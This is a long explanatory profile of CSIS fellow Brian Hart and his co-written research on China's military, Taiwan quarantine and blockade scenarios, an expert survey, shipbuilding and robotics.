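# Brian Hart of the CSIS China Power Project

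## Who is Brian Hart, and how did he come to study China?

Brian Hart is an American who studies China at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington, where he is a fellow and deputy director of the China Power Project. CSIS lists his subjects as Chinese foreign and security policy, China's military and defense industry, Taiwan's security, U.S.-China relations, and Chinese technology policy. He also helps lead Hidden Reach, a CSIS initiative that uses satellite images and public data to study little-noticed sources of China's influence.

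Between May and September 2026, Hart published on gallium (a metal that chipmakers need), a new aircraft carrier, possible Chinese intelligence sites in Cuba and China's base in Djibouti, and wrote an article for *Foreign Affairs*. He co-wrote all of these with colleagues. He also co-hosts the program's podcast and talks to reporters.

### CSIS, the China Power Project and Hidden Reach

CSIS was founded in 1962. *The Power of Innovation* (Kennedy 2026), a CSIS study of Chinese technology, reprints the institute's standard description of itself as a bipartisan nonprofit that takes no specific policy positions and attributes the views in each publication solely to its authors. A CSIS report with Hart's name on it therefore expresses his views and those of any co-authors, often two or three other people, rather than the institute's.

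The China Power Project is the part of CSIS that studies China's military, security policy, foreign policy and relations with Taiwan. CSIS's *China Power Project* describes a wider scope, with five areas of Chinese capability: military, economic, social, technological, and international image and engagement. The project's website, ChinaPower, uses charts and expert commentary to answer questions such as what China really spends on its military. The charts compare China with other countries because, according to CSIS's *About ChinaPower*, nobody can judge a country's power in isolation. A steering committee of experts reviews each indicator, and readers can download most of the data for free. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, pays for the site, which by its own account promotes no particular conclusion about where China's rise will lead.

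Hart describes the project more narrowly, and his description is probably closer to its staff's daily work. In *HNC and SAIS Alum Brian Hart* (2024), an interview with the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, where he once studied, he explained that CSIS has several China programs and that his goes deeper into security, while others cover economics, finance or domestic politics.

Unlike the website's comparisons of national statistics, Hidden Reach relies on open-source analysis, which draws on public material such as satellite images, company records and official documents. According to CSIS's *Hidden Reach*, the initiative aims to fill in the parts of China's expansion abroad that Beijing's official narrative leaves out. It has examined shipyards that build for both civilian and military customers, suspected listening posts in Cuba, and space cooperation with poorer countries. In CSIS's *Shedding Light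 on China's Hidden Reach*, a podcast episode from February 2024, the examples Hart and his colleague Matthew Funaiole discussed included ground stations in South America and civilian research ships that collect intelligence. Hart is one of several people behind the initiative and doesn't write everything it publishes. Three other people wrote its June 2025 study of Chinese port projects in Latin America and the Caribbean, for instance.

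### From Wake Forest to Nanjing

Hart graduated magna cum laude from Wake Forest University, a private university in North Carolina, with a BA with honors in politics and international affairs. His CSIS biography doesn't give the year, but Wake Forest's *Departmental Honors Archive* lists a Brian Hart among nine politics students who graduated with honors in 2016. The archive gives only names, so the date is an inference, though the name, department and honors all match. The department requires a grade average of 3.8 in the major for honors.

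He also did research at Wake Forest, though CSIS doesn't give the topic. By his own account, his undergraduate work made it clear to him that he wanted a field focused on China. He wanted to improve his Chinese and spend time in the country, so his top choices for graduate school were the Johns Hopkins University School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) in Washington, which trains graduate students in international affairs, and the linked Hopkins-Nanjing Center, which Johns Hopkins runs jointly with Nanjing University in eastern China.

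Hart earned a graduate certificate in China studies at the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, which opened in 1986. *The Hopkins-Nanjing center* (2025), an article in the journal *Chinese as a Second Language*, calls it the first educational collaboration between an American and a Chinese university since the 1940s. The center offers one- and two-year graduate programs in Chinese history, international politics, economics, law, and energy and the environment, and its foreign students do much of their work in Chinese.

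Hart went to Nanjing to study Chinese domestic politics rather than the military, and he was particularly interested in how the Chinese Communist Party reorganizes its institutions. He did an independent study of these reforms with Professor Qi Lingling, and in the interview he singled out the evolution of "leading small groups" (领导小组).

These groups have no close equivalent in Washington. Each Chinese ministry or party department answers to its own superiors, but a subject like Taiwan or foreign policy involves many of them, including diplomats, soldiers, spies, propaganda officials and trade officials. A leading small group puts senior people from the relevant bodies on one committee, which agrees on a common policy and then presses everyone to carry it out. The groups publish little about their meetings or even their membership, so outsiders have to piece together what they do from news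 reports and officials' biographies. They gained influence under Xi Jinping, who became party leader in 2012. Xi took the chair of several, and in 2018 the party turned some of them, including the one for foreign affairs, into permanent commissions. If Hart left Wake Forest in 2016, he was studying the groups around the time the party was reorganizing them.

### The turn to security

After Nanjing, Hart earned a master's degree with honors in China studies and international economics at SAIS. (The Hopkins-Nanjing Center calls it a master's in international relations, which is most likely the degree's general title, with the other two subjects as its specialties.) While at the school's Washington campus, he took a course on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. He called the course "foundational" to his understanding of the Chinese military and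 credited his later work at CSIS with deepening that knowledge.

Hart described his move from studying party institutions to studying the military as a gradual shift. The two subjects overlap because the PLA belongs to the party, not the state, and its high command, the Central Military Commission, is a party body that Xi chairs. A student who has spent months working out how party committees reach decisions is already partway to understanding who gives the army its orders.

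Hart kept writing about party institutions after he joined the China Power Project. Jamestown Foundation's *Brian Hart*, an author page at the Washington research institute that publishes the journal *China Brief*, lists two articles. One concerns a new target date for the modernization of the PLA. The other analyzes the "group study" sessions at which the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, gathers for instruction on a chosen theme. It starts from a session in June 2021, when Hart was already at the project, and supports his remark that he continued similar work at CSIS while moving toward security.

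Before he joined the project he did research at three other places besides Wake Forest:

- Trivium China is an advisory firm. CBBC's *Trey McArver*, a profile of its co-founder, describes its business as helping multinational companies and international investors plan their China strategies.
- The Project 2049 Institute is a think tank in the Washington area that works on security in Asia, with much attention to the PLA and Taiwan.
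- The Freeman Chair in China Studies is a senior post at CSIS with a research program around it. CSIS named Edgard Kagan, a former U.S. ambassador to Malaysia, to the chair in 2026.

Hart's biographies don't date these posts, so it is unclear what order he held them in or whether any overlapped with his studies. McArver founded Trivium in 2017, so Hart worked there after that. According to *Brian Hart*, a short profile on the national security news site The Cipher Brief, his research for all three was on Chinese politics and foreign policy. That fits with the interview, in which his focus on the military came late and developed mostly at CSIS.

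### Titles at CSIS

Hart's CSIS biography doesn't include the year he joined the China Power Project. *Breaking Down China's 2020 Defense Budget*, by Bonnie Glaser, Funaiole and Hart, is the earliest dated record of him there. The May 2020 paper examines that year's Chinese military spending, and he is listed in the author note as a research associate. Glaser directed the project until 2021.

His later titles can only be dated roughly. He was an associate fellow at some point in or after 2021. That is his title on the undated Jamestown page, which has two articles. *China's 2027 Goal Marks the PLA's Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization* (Hart, Glaser and Funaiole, 2021) is the older one and came out in March 2021. By February 2024 he was a fellow, the title with which he was introduced in the podcast episode on Hidden Reach. He may have been one by March 2023. His Cipher Brief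 profile uses that title and links to an article about remarks that Qin Gang, then China's foreign minister, made during a session of parliament. Qin held that office for only about seven months, so the article must date from March 2023, though someone could have updated the profile afterwards.

Hart was still a fellow in the June 2024 interview, but by about September 2025 he was deputy director and fellow, according to the notes to an episode of CSIS's *ChinaPower* podcast with the writer Dan Wang. His CSIS biography doesn't give an exact date for this last promotion.

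CSIS's summary of his interests changed over the same period. In February 2024 it listed foreign and security policy, military modernization, U.S.-China relations and Taiwan. The current version adds the defense industrial base and Chinese technology policy. These additions match his recent publications on shipyards, satellites and critical metals, but they are only weak evidence that his interests changed, since the older Cipher Brief profile already mentions technological competition between the U.S. and China.

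Outside CSIS, Hart is a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a large American foreign policy organization. According to CFR's *Stephen M. Kellen Term Member Program*, the council elects a class of people between the ages of thirty and thirty-six each year to five-year terms and brings them together with senior figures in the field. Term membership is a mark of early promise more than of seniority. Hart also belongs to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit that arranges exchanges and dialogues between the two countries.

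The third is a fellowship with the Penn Project, for which he also wrote a paper. The University of Pennsylvania lists him with fourteen others, in biographies that seem to date mostly from 2024. Few of them do similar work. The group includes lawyers, climate specialists, a scholar of sovereign wealth funds and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how new technologies change the balance between great powers. About half of the fifteen held university posts, and doctorates were common. Hart was a think tank researcher with a master's degree.

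### Why a think tank, and why in Chinese

Hart told the Hopkins-Nanjing Center that he chose a think tank because he liked the mix of research and public engagement, and the contact with both policymakers and academics. It also let him learn from people with decades of experience early in his career, and gave him room to find his own path. He likewise advised current students to find a niche and invest in it, because China is too large a subject for anyone to master completely, but said they needn't know their niche when they graduate.

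His other advice was to keep up the language. He reads something in Chinese "pretty much every day", either news from Xinhua (the state news agency) and *People's Daily* (the party's newspaper) or academic articles by Chinese scholars. He says an analyst in Washington can too easily end up just talking to other Americans about China. He also noted that many foreigners can travel in China and hold a conversation, but far fewer can work through a policy paper or a journal article, which takes a separate vocabulary. He credited Nanjing with teaching him this skill. Because it fades, he has taken refresher courses since, and in one small class about two thirds of the students were fellow alumni of the center.

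The habit Hart described makes sense for his subject, though he described it in an alumni profile for a center with an obvious interest in hearing that its teaching pays off. Xinhua and *People's Daily* print what the party wants people to read, so they are good evidence of what the leadership has decided to emphasize, and in what words. They are much worse evidence of anything the leadership would prefer to keep quiet, such as what a new building at a naval base is for. Hart uses satellite images to study those things.

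## What does he argue about China's military and Taiwan?

Hart's two *China Brief* articles from 2021 rely on party and government texts. His later work on Taiwan, nearly all of it co-written, relies more on surveys of experts, hypothetical scenarios and Taiwanese flight data.

### The 2027 goal

The first article, from March 2021, is about a phrase that appeared in a party document in October 2020 and again in the five-year plan China adopted the following March. The plan calls for China to "ensure the achievement of the 2027 centennial military building goal." The PLA dates its founding to August 1, 1927, so 2027 is its centennial. Several newspapers and the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd took the phrase to mean that China had moved its deadline for a modern military forward from 2035 to 2027. Hart and colleagues replied that no evidence supported this.

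They mainly argue that the 2035 deadline was still in place. The same five-year plan lists "basically achieving" military modernization among its goals for 2035, and the party still wants a "world-class" military by mid-century. They also explain why the party would want another date. Since 1997, Chinese leaders have set out military modernization in three steps and revised them from time to time. The steps Xi announced in 2017 ended in 2020, 2035 and mid-century. Once 2020 had passed, only two were left, so keeping the format meant adding a new short-term step. Xi told military delegates in March 2021 that a new three-step arrangement started that year. Li Haitao, a senior colonel at China's National Defense University, gave its dates as 2027, 2035 and mid-century, though the article treats Li as a less authoritative source.

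The article also gives a political reason for the date. The party likes to tie its goals to anniversaries, and the PLA's centenary falls a few weeks before a party congress at which Xi will either step down or start a fourth term.

The texts support Hart and his co-authors well on the deadline. Their title, which says the goal is not "an expedited military modernization," goes a little further than the evidence. A defense ministry spokesman listed four elements of the goal, and the first two both start with "accelerating." One concerns the combined development of mechanization, information technology and artificial intelligence, and the other concerns doctrine, organization, personnel and weapons. So Chinese officials did want faster work, even though they kept the finishing date. Taylor Fravel, a PLA specialist at MIT, also saw no plan to be fully modern by 2027, in a passage that the Australian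 think tank Lowy Institute quotes. Fravel had commented on a draft of the article, so his support isn't entirely independent.

U.S. officials have since described 2027 in more alarming terms. According to a survey report by Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024), the U.S. intelligence community revealed that Xi had instructed the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by that year. The Pentagon was more cautious, saying that meeting the 2027 goals "could" make the PLA a more credible tool for unification. According to CSIS's *Bad Idea*, General Mark Milley, then the top U.S. military officer, said China wanted to be able to invade and hold Taiwan by 2027 but might not intend to do so in the near term.

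Strictly speaking, these statements don't conflict with the article. An army can prepare for one operation eight years before it finishes its overall modernization, and an order to be ready is not a decision to attack. *The Next Taiwan Crisis*, a Council on Foreign Relations report by Sacks and Stares, also makes the second point. Sun's *Strategic Stability without Illusions* (2026) reports that the U.S. intelligence agencies' 2026 Annual Threat Assessment found that Chinese leaders have no plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification.

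The instruction weakens the article as a guide to why 2027 matters. If U.S. intelligence is right, the public documents that Hart and his co-authors cited omitted the most important fact about the date, and someone who read only their article would have thought the goal was mostly about continuity and propaganda. The Pentagon now treats the goal and Taiwan together. According to Erickson's (2026) summary in *Latest Pentagon Report*, its December 2025 assessment found that China had continued to progress toward the 2027 goal and toward the ability to fight over Taiwan, despite purges of senior officers.

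### What the Politburo studies

Hart wrote the other 2021 article, *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, alone. Using the *People's Daily* list, he sorted all 151 Politburo study sessions since 2002 into eleven topic categories plus "other," then compared the 77 held under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, with the 74 held under Xi up to that point.

Sessions on economics and finance fell from 18 to 9. Those on party affairs rose from 10 to 17, becoming the largest category, while security and military affairs rose from 4 to 9 and foreign affairs from none to 6. The technology sessions also became more specific, with separate ones on artificial intelligence, blockchain and quantum science. Hart attributes some of this to China's growth into a major power but much of it to Xi, who controls many of the bodies that propose topics and can probably veto the final choice.

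Anyone with the same list could repeat the exercise, which is a strength. But the numbers are small, so sorting a few sessions differently would noticeably shrink the rise in military topics. The party also publicizes the sessions, so they show what leaders want officials and the public to see them studying.

### Quarantine and blockade

In 2024 the China Power Project began examining what China could do to Taiwan without invading. Hart wrote the first two reports in the series with project director Bonny Lin, Funaiole, Samantha Lu and Truly Tinsley. According to CSIS's *Measures Short of Invasion*, a third report estimates how much trade passes through the Taiwan Strait.

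CSIS's *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* distinguishes a quarantine, which law enforcement leads to control sea or air traffic in an area, from a blockade, which the military leads. The series depends on this distinction, which other writers often blur. In a quarantine, China's coast guard would be in front and the navy behind it. Food and medicine could still get through, because the purpose would be to make shipping companies and foreign governments follow Chinese rules, and so show that Beijing decides who enters Taiwan. A blockade would try to cut the island off, possibly with missiles and mines. The paper considers a quarantine more likely than either a blockade or an invasion in the near term.

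In the smaller of their two quarantine scenarios, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" with 48 hours' notice. Every cargo ship and tanker bound for Taiwan must first file a declaration with the Chinese authorities. More than ten patrol ships wait off Kaohsiung, the port that handled an estimated 57 percent of Taiwan's maritime trade in 2022. About 20 boats of the maritime militia (fishing vessels with trained and armed crews) spread along the coast, and nearly 30 warships stay farther away to discourage interference. In a week, Chinese officers stop and search only one or two ships, all Taiwanese-owned. If about three quarters of shipping companies comply, Beijing has done well and can start withdrawing ships, though it keeps a considerable force in the area. The larger scenario covers the whole island, with more than three dozen patrol ships, an aircraft carrier and at least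 one or two boardings a day for over two weeks.

China has the ships to do this, with over 150 oceangoing coast guard vessels to Taiwan's ten. The United States has too few coast guard ships in the region to respond in kind, and Hart and his coauthors expect it to hesitate before sending navy warships against China's coast guard.

There is less evidence that China plans to quarantine Taiwan. Hart and his coauthors found no public Chinese doctrine on quarantines, so they inferred their scenarios from recent behavior. In April 2023, for example, a Chinese maritime agency announced "on-site inspections" of ships in the strait, though there were no reports that any took place. In early 2024, Chinese coast guard officers boarded a Taiwanese tourist boat near Kinmen, a Taiwanese-held island group close to the mainland. Hart and his coauthors also had to guess whether shipping companies would comply.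 They point out that many airlines obeyed when China declared an air defense zone over the East China Sea in 2013, but reporting a flight is a smaller concession than asking Beijing's permission to enter a Taiwanese port.

For a blockade there is doctrine to work from. Lin, Hart and colleagues, in *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, start from *Science of Campaigns*, a 2006 Chinese military textbook that describes a "joint blockade campaign" to sever an enemy's economic and military links with the outside world. Lin, Funaiole and Hart drew the same contrast in an October 2024 talk, which NSI's *China's Options for Taiwan Short of an Invasion* (2024) summarizes. The report has three scenarios:

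- **All-out kinetic blockade.** The PLA first strikes targets in Taiwan to gain control of information, the air and the sea. After a week it pauses to offer talks and let civilians leave, and it is prepared to enforce the blockade for months. The authors consider this the likeliest of the three and the closest to Chinese doctrine.
- **Mining blockade.** Submarines secretly lay mines outside the main ports during an exercise, and the mines activate later. China launches cyberattacks but doesn't bomb the island.
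- **Limited blockade.** This is much the same without the mines. It is the easiest to reverse, but it leaves Chinese ships the most exposed, and the authors think it the least likely.

Taiwan would be vulnerable to any of these because it imports about 97 percent of its energy and reportedly has less than two months of coal and natural gas in reserve. But Hart and his coauthors call a blockade "a serious gamble" for Beijing, because Taiwan might hold out and China might then have to invade.

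Other researchers mostly agree with them about that gamble. The title of War on the Rocks' *A Chinese Economic Blockade of Taiwan Would Fail or Launch a War* sums up its argument. *Lights Out?*, a separate CSIS study based on 26 wargames, found that China could cause serious hardship, especially by attacking energy supplies, but that any blockade could grow into a large war. The wargames were about blockades, so they don't show whether Beijing would find a quarantine safer.

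### The expert survey

Both reports cite a survey that the project ran with a Taiwanese think tank from November 28 to December 15, 2023. Lin and colleagues questioned 52 experts on the American side and 35 from Taiwan. The think tank helped choose the participants from Taiwan. The table gives the percentage of each group that agreed with a statement.

| Statement | U.S. experts | Taiwan experts |
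|---|---|---|
| China can now carry out a quarantine | 90 | 62 |
| China can now carry out a blockade | 80 | 60 |
| China can now carry out an invasion | 27 | 17 |
| China would sustain intense fighting for at least a year | 71 | 51 |
| China would be willing to use nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan | 44 | 11 |
| The 2027 deadline affects which option China picks | 13 | 6 |
| A Taiwan Strait crisis is likely in 2024 | 67 | 57 |

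The experts thought a quarantine was Beijing's most likely move if it only wanted to punish Taiwan, and its least likely if it wanted unification immediately. In the second case, about 80 percent of both groups expected a blockade with heavy use of force. Of the U.S. experts, 96 percent were at least moderately confident that the United States would fight an invasion. Only 13 percent were completely confident that it would intervene against a quarantine, which is one reason the quarantine report describes that option as attractive to Beijing.

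The survey collected opinions from an invited group that included some of the people doing the research. Lin and Shen Ming-Shih, who co-wrote the survey report, are on its list of respondents. The list also includes several specialists who are thanked for their advice in the quarantine and blockade reports, so the survey isn't an independent check on those reports. The samples are also small enough that 6 percent of the Taiwan group is two people.

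Survey respondents predicted the most escalatory thing China would do in 2024 if it disliked the result of Taiwan's January presidential election. About 60 percent of the U.S. experts said large military exercises, while nearly half of the Taiwan experts expected nothing beyond nonmilitary pressure. The U.S. experts were closer. William Lai, whom Beijing considers a separatist, won the election, and three days after his inauguration in May, China began two days of large exercises around the island.

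The project has run similar polls before and since. In 2022, 77 percent of 64 experts thought China would invade immediately if Taiwan declared independence (CSIS, *Survey Results*). The latest poll, *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), covers U.S.-China relations more broadly.

### The risk of war around 2027

In May 2025 Hart, Lin and John Culver, a former CIA analyst, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the rising risk of war over Taiwan. What appears to be the same text also circulates under the byline Vandenbroeck, with the title *Beijing's Worry About the Future Could Spur a Deadly Miscalculation Soon*. It argues that China could well use force around 2027, most likely through miscalculation.

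The authors think Chinese leaders compare Lai more with Chen Shui-bian than with his predecessor, Tsai Ing-wen. As president in 2008, Chen held a referendum on joining the United Nations under the name Taiwan. Before the vote, China put missile units near the strait on alert, and the United States positioned aircraft carriers in the region. The crisis passed when low turnout invalidated the referendum and Chen's party lost the presidency. China's military is now far stronger, so a similar confrontation would be more dangerous.

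They also see a change in what sets off Chinese exercises. Earlier major drills followed trips abroad by Taiwan's leaders or their meetings with senior U.S. officials, but the three named exercises in Lai's first year all responded to things he said in Taiwan. The PLA now gives little or no warning, which makes it harder to tell a drill from the start of an attack.

Washington adds to the risk in two ways. Chinese analysts doubt that President Trump would defend Taiwan, which might tempt Beijing to push harder. They also expect his national security team to keep strengthening ties with Taipei, which might persuade Beijing that it has to act. The authors want the administration to make its resolve much clearer.

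The essay is least consistent with Hart's earlier work on timing. It gives two reasons to worry about 2027: Lai may provoke China before the next presidential election, and Xi has set that year as the deadline for being able to take Taiwan by force. The authors add that Xi's generals are unlikely to tell him they have missed it, so he may feel more confident than he should. This is plausible, but a guess about what officers would say in private. The essay also refers to Xi's "push to accelerate the PLA's modernization," while the 2021 article argued against reading 2027 as an acceleration. The two can be reconciled, since one is about the end date and the other about pace and Taiwan, but Hart clearly now emphasizes the danger more.

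No one seems to have published a direct reply to the essay by Lin, Culver and Hart. Wuthnow (2025) covers similar ground in *The Greatest Danger in the Taiwan Strait*. He distinguishes an unprovoked war, which China would start if it expected an easy victory, from a "war of necessity," which it would fight whatever the consequences after Taiwan crossed a red line. Lin, Culver and Hart worry about both at once, because Xi could be overconfident and Beijing could also think that a Taiwanese president is about to cross the line.

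### Where did the planes go?

The essay also used a figure Hart charted in February 2025. In 2024 the PLA flew 3,075 sorties into Taiwan's air defense identification zone (ADIZ), 81 percent more than in 2023. An ADIZ is airspace in which a government asks aircraft to identify themselves, and it extends well beyond the government's own airspace. According to the essay, the flights are meant to undermine Taiwan's claim to the air and sea around it and to make Chinese activity harder to track.

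Chinese military flights near Taiwan then fell. Bloomberg's *China Sends Fewer Flights Near Taiwan in Sign of Training Shift* (2026) reported that an average of 5.4 aircraft a day crossed the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait, in January 2026, the lowest level of Lai's presidency. There were no flights from February 27 to March 6, the longest gap since Taiwan began publishing the data in 2020, according to The Strategist's *China's air force has gone quiet around Taiwan* (2026). Chinese warships stayed in the area during that time. StratNews Global's *Chinese Military Flight Near Taiwan Drops To Lowest In Years* put the year's total in the ADIZ by then at 460, down 46.5 percent from a year earlier.

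Chris Buckley covered the lull in the *New York Times* on March 11, in a story that a Puerto Rican newspaper reprinted as *China's military has quietly cut flying near Taiwan*. CSIS lists the story among those that cite Hart, but the list doesn't include his comment. Other analysts disagreed about the cause. Defense News (2026) listed theories including high fuel prices, China's annual political meetings in March and a wish not to annoy Trump before he met Xi. Bloomberg suggested a change in training. Drew Thompson, a former U.S. defense official who took part in the 2023 survey, told AP that the uncertainty was itself a risk (*What to know about the falloff in China's military flights around Taiwan*, 2026).

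The decline lasted too long for a short-term cause like the March meetings to explain all of it. Zhang (2026) reported in July, in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low*, that flights in the first half of 2026 were at a three-year low while coast guard patrols increased. Coast guard activity would likely increase if China were practicing for a quarantine, but the increase could also just be a cheaper way to keep up the pressure.

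Flights picked up in November. Taiwan's defense ministry reported 49 aircraft in the 24 hours to the morning of November 3, the most in one day in 2026 up to then, though *今年單日新高！49架出海31架越線 西南延伸至東部外海* (吳, 2026) noted that the year's total was still clearly below 2025's. *共軍11月4度聯合警巡 投票日未見共機* (黃, 2026) added up the ministry's daily reports for November 1 to 29 and counted 317 aircraft. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) gives 294 for the month from the same ministry, probably because it counts only some of the flights. Neither number is directly comparable with Hart's 3,075, because the ministry's daily totals include aircraft that never enter the ADIZ.

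Most Chinese flights in November came in bursts, often during joint patrols with the navy. The ministry counted fewer than ten aircraft on 19 of the 29 days. It detected none in the 24 hours covering Taiwan's local elections on November 28, but nine Chinese warships and four other government vessels were still around the island.

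## What has he written about China's technology and AI?

Hart mostly writes about technology where it affects trade or the military. He wrote one paper alone, on military-civil fusion, and longer pieces with colleagues on shipyards, robots and gallium. AI comes up in some of these, but none is mainly about it.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of linking its civilian economy and research with its military, so that advances in one serve the other. Xi raised it to a national strategy in 2017 and set up a commission to oversee it. The policy creates a problem for other governments because a foreign company that does business with a Chinese civilian firm can help the PLA without knowing it.

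During Trump's first term, a presidential proclamation made ties to organizations involved in China's military-civil fusion strategy a reason to refuse visas to Chinese students and researchers. In *How Should the U.S. Respond to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy?*, published after Biden took office, the analyst Elsa Kania asked other specialists whether to continue the Trump administration's approach or adjust it.

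Hart took up a similar question in "Renewing America's Approach to Countering China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy," which he wrote as a fellow of the Penn Project on the Future of US-China Relations. The paper is dated February 19, 2025, and appears in the project's *National Security Papers*. The title suggests that Hart wants Washington to keep opposing military-civil fusion but to update its methods. According to the project's *Project Statement*, his group of fellows went to Beijing in July 2024 to talk with Chinese counterparts and do research for their papers, then took drafts to policymakers in Washington that September.

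A month after the paper came out, Hart and two colleagues published a detailed study of one industry where the policy is well advanced.

### Shipyards

*Ship Wars* (Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs, 2025) examines how foreign companies that buy merchant ships from China may be helping to pay for its navy. It focuses mainly on the China State Shipbuilding Corporation (CSSC), a state-owned group that builds both merchant ships and warships. In 2024, CSSC built more commercial tonnage than the whole U.S. shipbuilding industry has built since the Second World War.

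The authors sorted all 307 Chinese shipyards active between 2019 and 2024 by how closely they are tied to the military. They used commercial databases of ships and companies, satellite images, and Chinese-language documents.

| Type of yard | Number of yards | Share of China's commercial tonnage (%) | Foreign buyers' share of the yards' output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSSC yards that build warships | 12 | 17 | 75 |
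| Other CSSC yards | 23 | 23 | 76 |
| Yards of other state-owned firms | 46 | 24 | 58 |
| Private or foreign-owned yards | 226 | 36 | 71 |

A few of these numbers differ elsewhere in the report, but not by enough to change the overall findings. In one passage, for instance, foreign buyers take 72 percent of the warship yards' commercial output, not 75.

The argument is that a shipyard has to pay for its docks, maintenance and research whatever it builds, so if merchant ships cover much of that expense, each warship costs the navy less. CSSC has plenty of civilian income to help cover these costs, since only 23 percent of its 2023 revenue came from defense, compared with an average of 56 percent for major defense firms.

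Naval orders, in turn, keep Chinese yards busy during shipbuilding's severe slumps, while foreign competitors shrink or close. Funaiole and colleagues cite an estimate that an aircraft carrier gives a yard as much work as ten supertankers. *Murky Waters*, a CSIS feature on the same industry, describes how merchant orders keep shared production lines running in peacetime.

China earned $165 billion from commercial ship exports between 2019 and 2024, and Hart and his coauthors estimate that CSSC received at least $66 billion of it. They assume that CSSC's share of export revenue matches its 40 percent share of production. Their tonnage figures put CSSC's share of foreign purchases at about 43 percent, so the estimate is reasonable if CSSC's ships sell for about as much per ton as other builders'.

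Evergreen, the Taiwanese shipping company, had 15 percent of its active fleet built at Chinese yards that also make warships, including ships designed for landings across the Taiwan Strait. Funaiole and colleagues say only that the buyers are responding to prices, which Chinese subsidies have helped keep low.

How much of this money reaches the navy is much less certain. In their summary, Hart and his coauthors say that commercial revenues "effectively subsidize China's naval expansion." In their detailed discussion of CSSC's finances, they say only that this income "likely" helps absorb fixed costs, and they note that the company publishes few details about where its profits go. They point to big expansions at its main yards, including a $2.6 billion project in Shanghai, but bigger yards can also build more merchant ships. If foreign orders fell, Beijing could make up some of the lost income.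 Academic estimates in the report put its shipbuilding subsidies at $91 billion between 2006 and 2013, equal to 46 percent of the industry's revenue. Foreign orders very probably make Chinese warships cheaper, but it doesn't follow that China would build many fewer without those orders.

The Signal (2025) cites Hart on how the industry changed, but it goes further than the report and says any country ordering a ship is also sending money and technology to the PLA. The report doesn't support that. More than a third of China's commercial tonnage comes from private or foreign-owned yards, and the report found only limited evidence of military work at those yards.

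The evidence on technology is firmer because the equipment ended up in particular warships. From the early 2000s, the German firm MTU and the formerly French firm SEMT Pielstick licensed their diesel engines for manufacture in China. Between 2001 and 2022, the Chinese navy received at least 528 of these engines for vessels including destroyers, frigates and attack submarines. European law allowed this because the engines also have civilian uses. In 1993, a Ukrainian company licensed a gas turbine to China and supplied the full technical documents. By 2004, a Chinese firm had its own version.

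Funaiole and colleagues make seven recommendations. The most specific is to charge fees on Chinese-built ships that dock in the United States, with higher rates for ships from CSSC yards. They also want Washington to cut its remaining financial ties with CSSC, watch for yards that change their production to avoid penalties, and persuade allies to avoid the yards most closely tied to the military without asking them to boycott all of China. For the longer term, they advise investing in American yards, attracting South Korean and Japanese money to them, and building more capacity in friendly countries.

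The graded fee is a sensible way to hurt CSSC, the Chinese navy's main supplier, but shipowners could avoid the top rate by ordering from China's private yards. One of these, New Times, is the country's largest commercial producer, and another ranks third. Orders that moved there would cost CSSC money without giving South Korea, Japan or the United States more work, which is why the proposals for new capacity matter.

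The United States began charging port fees in October 2025 and suspended them the next month as part of a trade truce with China. Before the fees began, Funaiole, Hart and Powers-Riggs (2025), in *Are U.S. Policies Eroding China's Dominance in Shipbuilding?*, doubted that the fees and a bill in Congress would fundamentally change the incentives behind ship orders. On October 16, CSIS published another analysis by the three, "U.S. Policies Only Temporarily Shake China's Shipbuilding Dominance." Funaiole (2026) testified to Congress in July 2026 that China accounted for more than 53 percent of world shipbuilding output in 2025 and the United States for effectively zero. Those figures aren't a fair test of the fees, because shipowners usually order a large ship years before they receive it.

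### Robots

*Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers an industry with fewer obvious military ties. It looks separately at how many robots China uses, how many it makes, and how inventive its companies are. Hart is the third of six authors on this ChinaPower feature, so it is a weaker guide to his own views than the shipyard report.

China is furthest ahead in using industrial robots. It installed 295,000 in 2024, more than all other countries combined. These robots weld, cut, assemble and carry things in factories, and are most worthwhile for repetitive, high-volume work. Electronics factories installed 83,000 of them and car factories nearly 55,000. Installations grew fastest in food and drink, rising 86 percent in a year from a low base.

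The feature gives two figures for how automated Chinese factories are overall, 166 robots per 10,000 workers in one place and 470 in another, without explaining the difference. The two probably rest on different counts of factory workers. The authors compare the higher figure with 295 for the United States, which puts China ahead, but the lower one would put it well behind.

China now makes 57 percent of its industrial robots at home, whereas a decade ago it imported nearly three quarters of them. Chinese firms supply only 31 percent of the robots in the car industry, where Japanese and European companies have long been established, but 80 percent in food and drink and reportedly all of them in textiles. Grant-Chapman and colleagues take this as an early sign that Chinese companies are better at opening new markets. It could also mean that foreign companies see less profit in food, drink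 and textiles.

The authors have doubts about the domestic figures because companies can exaggerate robot purchases to collect subsidies, and start-ups can inflate their orders to look successful. They consider exports a better test. China's share of world industrial robot exports rose from 5.9 percent in 2020 to 16.7 percent in 2024.

Government money has helped China's robotics industry. Reuters reported more than $20 billion in subsidies in late 2024 and early 2025, and Guangzhou began paying a fifth of the price of locally made robots as early as 2014. But Hart and his coauthors think commercial advantages matter more. China already makes the motors, sensors and batteries that robots need, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much there as in the United States.

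Innovation is harder to measure. Chinese state media claimed that China accounted for about two thirds of the world's robotics patents in 2024, but patent counts don't measure how good the robots are. Chinese firms also made most of the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025. Hart and his coauthors wrote in February 2026 that China's leading firms were "years away at best from true autonomy" and that many demonstrations relied on a person controlling the robot remotely. Even a humanoid that worked well might lose out to a cheaper machine that does one job.

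An ordinary factory robot repeats programmed movements. Developers of embodied AI, which controls machines acting in the physical world, want a robot that can see its surroundings, understand an instruction and work out the movements for itself. Many use vision-language-action models, which combine those abilities in one system. The same software could run a wheeled or four-legged robot, so the research would still be useful if humanoids failed.

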